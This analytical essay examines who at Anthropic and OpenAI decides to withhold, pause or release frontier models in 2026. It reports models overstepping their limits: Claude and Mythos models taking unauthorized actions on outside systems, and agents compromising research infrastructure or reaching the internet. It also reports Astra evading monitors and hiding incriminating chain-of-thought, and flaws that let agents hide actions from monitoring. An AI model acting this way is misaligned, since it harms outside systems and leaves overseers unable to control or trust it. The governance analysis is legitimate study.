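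OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, suggests that practice has changed. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The default is therefore to wait before OpenAI's own staff use a model for practical work, as well as before customers use it. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

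The post is less definite about who conducts the reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews every deployment within the framework's scope. If the November phrase describes a new rule, somebody now chooses which determinations the SAG sees and could keep a contested model away from the group without overruling it. But the phrase may just be loose wording, meant to include the many matters in the post that the older framework did not routinely send to the SAG, such as how to isolate a model during training. The published framework will presumably clarify this when it appears.

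### Anthropic's policy and its competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) used to restrict the company regardless of what anyone else did. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could immediately provide, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until those safeguards were ready.

Version 3.0 changed this in February 2026. Anthropic explains why in the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers together. If one paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation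 has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once a model could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, the policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to succeed. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection. It "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, but it has accepted some commitments that apply when it is confident other relevant developers are meeting the same standard.

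Anthropic's reasoning is fairly persuasive if competitors would ignore a pause, but much less so if a pause by one leading company would embarrass others into following or push a government to act. A further weakness is that every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

The argument that a company must keep its place in safety research is also weaker against withholding a model than against pausing training. A company that stops training falls behind in the research itself. One that finishes a model and withholds it from the public gives up revenue that pays for future research, but it can still study the model and use it to build better safeguards for the next one. A chief executive who made this argument against withholding a model would need to explain why her company couldn't do the research with the model in-house.

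Making a rule conditional also gives more influence to whoever judges the conditions. Under an unconditional rule, the decision depended mostly on whether the safeguards were adequate, and a tester could show that they were not. Now someone must also consider what competitors are doing and whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Testers know little about either, so their reports are likely to carry less weight with their superiors on these questions.

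The May 2025 version committed Anthropic to maintaining the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company describes its present governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. Version 3 adds an approval requirement, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. If a decision to go ahead with a model is based partly on its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what other companies' models already make possible, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. The Trust is an independent body that can choose some of Anthropic's directors.

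Suppose Anthropic has a model that would be too dangerous to release if it were the only one of its kind, but two competitors already sell something nearly as capable. Executives who want to release it on those grounds need the consent of both the directors and the trustees. The marginal-risk rule doesn't require that consent to withhold it. In terms of the reviewer models, Anthropic has added two vetoes over release in this type of case. They may catch fewer problems than two independent reviewers would, because the directors and trustees probably rely on the same risk assessment as the executives.

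OpenAI has a comparable rule. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. The framework names no special approver, so the chief executive presumably decides under the usual procedure, whereas Anthropic's executives would have to persuade two bodies they do not control.

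Anthropic must also publish Risk Reports, with some redactions, in which it states whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. GovAI points out that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptable, even when it decides to proceed. Such a statement would help outsiders reconstruct a decision, because it would show that doubts existed and that someone with authority went ahead anyway.

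In one passage of the RSP, Anthropic treats the chief executive as a possible source of danger. It recommends that once AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or dramatically speed up progress in AI, developers should restrict employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on how the company itself uses its models. This is a recommendation for the industry rather than a unilateral commitment, and it covers use rather than release. It would still be an unusual limit on a chief executive, who could withhold a model from the public but not use it however he liked.

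### Who can change the rules

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Anthropic (2026) defends frequent change on the grounds that the governance of a fast-moving technology should be "iterative". Some of the revisions may be trivial. But a rule that the company can rewrite in a few weeks offers dissenting researchers less protection than its wording suggests, especially if the people they disagree with control the revisions.

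At OpenAI, largely the same people apply the safety rules and decide whether to change them. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same procedure as its other recommendations. The chief executive can therefore change the standard as well as judge whether a model meets it. Changing the standard would probably attract more attention than interpreting it generously, because the framework is published and a new version is easy to notice.

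Critics have objected to this looseness. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the February revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but thinks its exact wording deserves less attention than usual because it is designed mainly to be flexible.

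The newsletter ailabwatch made a similar complaint about OpenAI in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It praises the 2025 version for having a more sensible structure and for taking seriously the risk that a model misbehaves while OpenAI's own staff use it. But it finds that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a critic's reading of the text and contains no evidence about how OpenAI behaves.

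The framework sets no required level of assurance, which makes it easier for the chief executive to overrule the SAG. If it required, for instance, that expert attackers fail in 99 of 100 attempts, and the SAG saw them succeed in five of 100, the chief executive would have to break the rule openly to launch. Under the actual wording, "sufficiently minimize", he can say that he read the same report and reached a different view, and the SAG would have no written standard to show that he was wrong.

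### One decider with advisers he appoints

OpenAI has published little in defense of giving one person the final say. The beta version of its framework lists "a final decision-maker" among the arrangement's aims, along with a dedicated testing team and an advisory group with varied expertise. One could add that a committee can put off a hard question for months, while one person with a deadline has to answer it. If a release goes badly, the public and the board know whom to blame, which they wouldn't if nine people had voted. The chief executive also controls the budget, and the framework makes him responsible for funding work on safeguards, so he can't blame someone else if that work isn't funded.

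The case for a single accountable decision-maker is stronger in principle than under OpenAI's actual rules. The final decision-maker can be "a person designated" by the chief executive, and the framework doesn't require the company to announce who that is. Blame can then fall on a deputy the public has never heard of, or on nobody in particular if the company writes that "we" decided. OpenAI would have to name the decision-maker each time to get the full benefit of having one.

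The usual objection is that advisers are a weak check on the person who appoints them. A chief executive who found a member of the SAG tiresome could let her one-year term run out instead of dismissing her. Members presumably understand this, and since they are company leaders with other jobs, they may depend on him for more than a committee seat.

Rotation also has a legitimate purpose. OpenAI wants "fresh and timely perspectives" in the group, and a committee whose members never changed could fall into a habit of approval. A longer fixed term without reappointment would still bring in new people, and the chief executive could not influence members by withholding reappointment. Board approval of appointments would help too. The beta version partly did this by having leadership consult the directors.

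An appointed committee can still make its advice hard to ignore. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decision and reasoning, so if the SAG found the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive launched anyway, the objection would be on record before any harm occurred. Colleagues could request a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information, and the SSC could demand the full version. A chief executive who expected trouble later might well prefer to delay the launch, even though the committee has no formal power to stop it.

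He might also avoid the problem by talking to the chair beforehand. If they agree informally that the safeguards need only a little more monitoring, the SAG can recommend deployment on that condition, and the record will show that everyone agreed. The procedure on paper is the same regardless of who persuaded whom.

OpenAI's publication rules don't help to distinguish the two. The company commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for deploying when it makes a major deployment. It makes no such commitment for a model it withholds, and it doesn't have to publish the SAG's advice in either case. The frameworks therefore establish who is entitled to decide, but they don't show how often OpenAI's leadership has rejected a recommendation, or whether its decisions were more or less cautious than the advice. The company's files should contain most of this information for each model that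 went through the SAG. An employee could ask for a summary of the recommendation and compare it with what happened, but the framework gives outsiders no right to that summary.

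## Anthropic's accounts of holding back Claude Mythos Preview and pausing training

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then, and said it would not offer the model to the general public. This is the company's best-known decision to withhold a model, and it did not come from its written policy. The fullest account is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which is more than 200 pages long and has a section on the release process.

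### From early training to restricted access

While Anthropic was still training Mythos, early signs suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. This worried the company, so it held its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review checked for behavior the developers had not intended, to make sure that Mythos would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

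In testing, Mythos found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Antena 3's *Anthropic nu va lansa ultimul său model AI*, a Romanian news report, relays two of the company's examples. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked it to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a working attack program the next morning. Anthropic writes that because of such findings, it decided to give the model to a small number of partners for defensive work.

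The table lists who acted at each step, according to the card's account of the release process and its sections on cyber tests and risk assessment. "Actor not named" means Anthropic writes only "we" or mentions nobody.

| Step | What Anthropic reports | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Concern during training | Early signs of very strong capabilities | Actor not named |
| Alignment review | 24 hours, before wide internal deployment | Actor not named |
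| Internal deployment | From 24 February | Actor not named |
| Cyber tests | Mythos exploits unknown flaws without help | Actor named, as a team: the Frontier Red Team |
| Risk assessment under the RSP | Catastrophic risks remain low | Actor named, by office: the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Withholding | Access for selected partners only | Actor not named |

Anthropic therefore identifies who tested the model and who assessed its risks, but not who decided what to do with it. According to an unconfirmed report, researchers reversed three days of Mythos's training in February. If they did so on their own authority, the research team made that decision, though it concerned a training run and not release.

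The date of the decision to withhold Mythos is also uncertain. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a critical post, argues that the company's launch partners had access weeks before the April announcement. If so, somebody approved the partner arrangement in late February or March. According to the post, Anthropic's policy requires it to discuss the risks of a much more capable model once it deploys that model publicly, but the company never defined public deployment. Anthropic apparently did not count the partners' early access as public deployment, and whoever decided this is unnamed too.

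### A decision the policy did not require

In a footnote to the card, Anthropic states that the decision to withhold Mythos "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model changes the company's latest assessment of risk. Through this procedure, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low with Mythos, and it judged that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic's account of the release process does not explain what, other than this procedure, led it to withhold the model.

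The two conclusions are compatible because Mythos could be too dangerous to release for a reason that the policy's risk assessment did not address. Anthropic assessed four risks under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misbehavior by the model itself, and the automation of research. Hackers' use of the model is not among them, and Anthropic covers it in a separate section of the card.

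The footnote does not rule out that the Responsible Scaling Officer argued for withholding Mythos, as any senior employee could, without using the powers of the office. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for regulatory purposes, under which a single incident with $1 billion in damage counts as catastrophic. A large cyberattack could cause that much damage, but Anthropic does not link this framework to the decision.

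Some of Anthropic's claims are easier to trust than others. The company could hardly have invented the date on which internal deployment began, because its own staff would have noticed. The footnote, which volunteers that Anthropic's policy hadn't required it to withhold Mythos, is believable because the company had rewritten that policy in February and could have presented the withholding as proof that the new version worked. Outsiders have no comparable reason to trust a company's account of who first proposed withholding a model, or of why the people in charge agreed. Only a few employees would know, and if they had argued about it, the company would still have good reason to write "we decided".

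### An executive judgment or a warning from testers

Anthropic's executives almost certainly approved Project Glasswing, the program that let selected partners use Mythos. Antena 3 reports that the company offered up to $100 million in usage credits through the program, and that the partners included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan. Testers couldn't have promised that much computing or negotiated with companies of that size on their own. But executives would have had to approve the program whoever suggested it, so their approval doesn't show whose idea it was.

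In Anthropic's account, the cyber findings came before the decision to withhold the model, which is some evidence against a top-down decision. The alarm during training is not evidence that the company had decided earlier, because the review it prompted dealt with damage to Anthropic's own systems. But Anthropic would probably have published the same sequence even if its chief executive had decided in advance, because a decision looks better when it follows from evidence.

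Some evidence suggests that testers raised a warning. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* summarizes a press report about Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom Anthropic pays to test whether hackers could misuse its models. Carlini tried Mythos in February, soon after the company made it available internally, and was staggered by what it could do. According to the summary, Anthropic's experts warned that Mythos could hack the systems that most modern computing runs on.

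A tester who warns that Mythos can break into every major browser might want Anthropic to shelve it, delay it for a month, or release it with better filters, so the warning alone isn't a recommendation to withhold the model. Giving it to a group of large companies so that they can repair their software first is a much more specific idea, and nothing published shows whether the testers proposed it. There is also no sign that they had to struggle to be heard, as the lead tester did in the invented case. Perhaps the findings were so stark that nobody needed persuading. In that case the test results mattered most, and it would make little difference who first said that Anthropic should withhold the model.

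### The skeptics' case

Some observers doubt that caution was Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published after Anthropic had released a version of the model to the public, sympathizes with cynics who regard the company's warnings as scaremongering for marketing. Gizmodo recalled that in 2019 OpenAI called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, while Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and two of his co-founders worked there. *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who complained of "purposely vague language" and wondered whether Anthropic wanted investment without scrutiny.

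Another version of this argument is that a company without enough computing power to serve everyone might prefer to describe a limited release as a safety measure. Serving some 50 organizations takes far less computing power than serving the public, and in April some government officials already worried that Anthropic had too little.

Thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, believes Anthropic's account of the danger because the company identified numerous bugs, the largest technology and security firms cooperated with it, and a bluff would have quickly backfired. He also thinks GPT-2 is a poor comparison, because OpenAI had a general worry about an unfamiliar technology, whereas Anthropic could point to specific attacks. These arguments make a good case that the danger is real, but a weaker one that Anthropic's motives were pure, since warning about a real danger can also promote the company.

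In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances. For Mythos, the claim of lost revenue is plausible, since Anthropic went about two months without selling its best model to most of its customers. It gave up less of its research lead, because its own staff had been using the model since February.

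Skeptics mainly question Anthropic's motive, but the motive doesn't establish who decided to withhold the model. A plan to create publicity or save computing power would presumably have come from executives, but so might a sincere wish to protect the world's software. Most likely, testers' findings made a general release look reckless, and executives then set up the partner program. It is unknown whether the testers also asked for the model to be withheld.

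### Who judged Fable 5 safe enough?

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor that the company offered to vetted partners on the same day. Anthropic had announced in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, so the release reversed the earlier outcome without necessarily departing from the company's plan. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* presented the release as a turnabout, less than three months after Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

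The main new safeguard was a set of filters. When a user asks Fable 5 for something risky in an area such as cybersecurity or biology, the system usually passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company had tested Fable 5 with internal safety evaluations, its own attacks on the safeguards, and attacks by outsiders. She said Anthropic had made the filters "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and that they would therefore also catch some legitimate work.

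In an interview for *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Penn attributed the timing to "us feeling more confident" in the safeguards. Neither report names the person or committee whose confidence was decisive. Penn managed the product, so her statement is good evidence that the product side wanted to launch. Knowing whether the Frontier Red Team agreed would be more informative, because that team studied the danger that had kept Mythos from the public.

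Because the policy had not required Anthropic to withhold Mythos, it presumably didn't specify when the company could stop doing so either. Anthropic said it first needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but it didn't define how much progress would be enough. Whoever imposed the restriction could apparently also decide when the safeguards were good enough. A tester who thought them inadequate would have had no written standard to appeal to, as under OpenAI's framework.

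Anthropic also faced commercial pressure. Nolan notes that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). This doesn't prove that revenue drove the decision to launch, but it makes it more useful to know who made the final decision.

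The release also gives some reason to doubt that a shortage of computing power alone had kept Mythos from the public. According to early data that Anthropic gave Nolan, at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without help from the weaker model, so the filters could not have saved much computing power. If capacity had been the whole problem, Anthropic could have raised prices or limited usage in April without waiting for better filters. But it may have acquired more computing power by June, so capacity could still have been part of the reason.

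Anthropic soon changed its mind about one safeguard. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026), published two days after the launch, reports the company's admission that it had struck the wrong balance. A day later, the government issued an order restricting Fable 5. At least one influential outsider, David Sacks, criticized the company and disagreed with its judgment.

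### Earlier delays, with and without names

Anthropic first held back a model in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said the company had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was not sure of the model's safety properties. He mentioned no alarming test result or dissenting tester, only uncertainty about a new technology. He attributed the decision to "we", but that matters less for a company that was about a year old. Its founders were researchers, so there may have been hardly any difference between a decision by executives and one by the research team.

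A smaller delay in February 2025 is much better documented. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic launched it slightly late.

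This was a bottom-up decision, and both the people who gave the warning and the person who accepted it are identified. The launch was imminent and would probably have gone ahead on time without the warning. According to the report, the safety team took its concern to the chief executive, even though the company's policy clearly covered biological weapons. Staff may have found him more useful than the formal procedure, or the report may have left the procedure out because a conversation makes a better story. Amodei, who called the delay "painful", is shown in a good light and seems to have been one of the report's sources.

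The case shows that researchers at Anthropic could delay a launch by about a week. Withholding Mythos from the public for two months was a much larger step, and the earlier case is only modest evidence that that decision came about in the same way.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems outside the company because a partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a fourth incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

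Anthropic then paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. None of these pauses amounts to withholding a finished model. The halt to external evaluations also made a release harder to judge, because it temporarily removed a source of evidence that the company did not control.

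Before the pauses, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed it too, and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. If they were right, staff pressure may have contributed to the pauses, but the letter can't be used to separate what the staff wanted from what the executives wanted.

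Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Ad hoc pauses also leave outsiders without a rule they can check to see who was supposed to make the decision.

### The delayed training run of November 2026

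Anthropic later moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes Amodei as saying the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said no particular incident or concern had prompted this delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the new date on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay. A spokesperson had confirmed a pretraining delay to Axios the week before.

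Of these episodes, this one looks most like a top-down decision. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Two months later, Anthropic slowed down without any published finding that forced it to. But Amodei doesn't claim the decision for himself. In the second essay, he writes "I" when he proposes laws and "we" when he describes what Anthropic has done.

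Anthropic's stock market filing suggests the delay had a different origin. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that the company disclosed a delay of more than a month, apparently the same one Amodei's essay describes, and said it was meant to strengthen protections against the theft of model weights. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so it is strong evidence that the delay was real. But Amodei's essay gives work on alignment as a further reason, which the filing does not. Security staff would naturally want better protection against theft, and they could have requested the delay before Amodei used it to argue for slowing the industry.

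Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's November announcement also covered a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* says these models had not met the standards the company considered necessary, and that it had separately limited internal use of one model while testing continued. Anthropic therefore made at least three kinds of decision, about starting a training run, releasing models and using them internally, and different people may have made each.

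Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reproduces a post that accuses Anthropic of presenting a six-week schedule slip as moral restraint. Amodei called a delay of that length substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though possibly for other reasons.

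Freedom Bunker also lists risk assessments before more powerful training runs among the essay's measures, and says the Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on them. If that is accurate, a named official now has a formal role in training decisions, though signing off on an assessment is not the same as deciding when a run starts. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with its progress by January, which does not specify whether the officer, the chief executive or somebody else has to be satisfied.

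## OpenAI's accounts of its 2026 pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI interrupted work on its most capable models several times, and in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Altman and at least five colleagues explained parts of this in public. None of the published quotations identifies who made any of these decisions, and OpenAI's own posts use "we".

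| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Where the concern came from | Who announced or explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down a service used for training | Discovery that agents had compromised research systems | OpenAI |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Internal tests and expert assessments | OpenAI |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week training pause and a held run | The July incident and the findings on Astra | OpenAI, with Altman and two other leaders |
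| 28 August | Restarted the held run | Not applicable | OpenAI, on 1 September |
| 3 September | Released Astra | Not applicable | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| About 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet during training | OpenAI |
| 28 September | Announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' internal tests | Head of safety systems, Saachi Jain |
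| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | Not applicable | OpenAI |

The sequence began when agents that OpenAI was testing reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's, without authorization. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. Its security team made repairs, and the cyber evaluations resumed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company shut down the service on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

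One team therefore knew of a security problem 15 days before the wider stop. Because the evaluations resumed, the team may have thought it had fixed the fault, or a warning may have been held up before it reached the company's leaders.

### The August finding on Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion "last night", based on evaluations from "the past few days" and expert assessments. The concern therefore came from people who tested or assessed the model, and OpenAI made it public within days.

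Such speed suggests that nobody disputed the finding for long. The decision could equally have come from a meeting of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that evening or a phone call to the chief executive, but OpenAI mentions neither.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI's post that day described a pause in internal work but did not mention delaying the release. The company confirmed the delay only on 1 September.

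The framework left OpenAI a good deal of choice. On 7 August, OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical, so on a narrow reading the rule about halting development did not apply. The company still chose to pause the activities that fell short of its new controls, and let the rest continue.

The written threshold still made the testers' position much stronger, because an executive who wanted to carry on as before would have had to argue that the evidence was too weak or that the existing controls were enough.

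Part of the slowdown had started before OpenAI announced its finding on Astra. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described it at the Black Hat security conference that week, saying the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

### Two explanations for the training pause

During the two-week pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. It separately held back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the July incident and the evidence that Astra might be Critical.

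OpenAI has not always given its two reasons for the pause equal weight. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its post on Astra that it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its training infrastructure.

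These explanations have different implications for who decided to pause. If Astra's possible rating was the cause, the framework called for action and the SAG had a role. If the incident in testing was the cause, someone chose to pause even though the incident didn't trigger the framework's thresholds, which concern what a model can do.

The dates make the incident the more likely cause of the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Early test results could have worried people sooner, but the formal finding can't have started the pause. The finding may well have prolonged the hold on the held run, which lasted until 28 August.

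Altman defended the slowdown without referring to a threshold. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. According to thezvi, he also told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down". These remarks are consistent with Altman having ordered the pause himself or having accepted his researchers' advice.

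Two other leaders explained the slowdown to reporters. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, admitted that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated its capabilities. Mia Glaese, a safety lead, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Constantin reports both remarks. Pachocki's admission matters for the bottom-up account because staff can hardly warn about a model they are not monitoring.

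The expense is evidence that senior people at least approved. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Altman told Heath that the company had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. A team of testers is unlikely to control a budget of that size, although it could have asked for the money.

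Researchers may have influenced the pause because they were hard to replace. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued to Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, had recently left, as had the head of ethics, the chief futurist and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. If Freedman is right, executives were responding to the risk of more resignations, even if nobody had warned them about a particular model. But he is an outsider, and Axios does not report that any executive gave this reason.

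Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. OpenAI's statements don't make clear which was the case in August.

### Clearing Astra for release

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and said in the same post that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The public therefore learned for certain that the model needed safeguards only after the company had finished judging them.

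OpenAI published some of its evidence. In tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also gave the models very hard or impossible tasks, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, though OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. The framework sets no required refusal rate, so somebody had to decide that 91.5%, combined with the other protections, was enough.

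Some results weighed against release. OpenAI's staff monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to perform sabotage. OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitoring, and that the model was less likely overall to break safety restrictions. This is a reasonable argument for release, but a cautious committee could have asked for another month based on the same results.

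OpenAI did withhold some of Astra's capabilities. An unnamed spokesperson told reporters that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber capabilities at first. According to Fortune (2026), the company sees selling cyber defense as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. The people selling to security customers therefore had a strong interest in who received access, but it is unknown whether they helped choose.

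Brockman announced the rollout on 3 September. "At this level of capability, safety has to become our top priority," he said, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. His role in the launch shows that a top executive supported it, but not whether the SAG had recommended it.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI gave some staff the power to stop work without asking an executive. Under the procedure it announced on 18 August, automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false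 positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The lead tester in the invented case had to show that a launch was dangerous, whereas these teams must stop the activity unless they can show that the alert was wrong. They can do so without proof that the model has misbehaved and without Altman's approval.

The teams can stop a workload, such as one training run or one evaluation, but not a release. A team could halt a training run and still have no say later in whether OpenAI sells the finished model. Pausing a run by mistake wastes some computing and staff time, so the company can let many people order a pause. If the same teams could block a launch, a mistake might cost the company weeks of sales.

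OpenAI doesn't make clear what happens if the three teams disagree. Each team has a veto if its doubt alone is enough to stop the work, but the protection is much weaker if any one team can clear the alert, as in the earlier example of three reviewers. OpenAI also doesn't specify who may restart the work, and an executive who could restart it after an hour would have most of the real authority.

The procedure works only if the monitors detect a problem. In October two organizations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

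The September pause followed an incident in which an agent in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable systems. The alerted teams could have stopped that run under the 30-minute rule, though the press accounts do not establish that they did. The wider pause went beyond that rule and needed someone with more authority.

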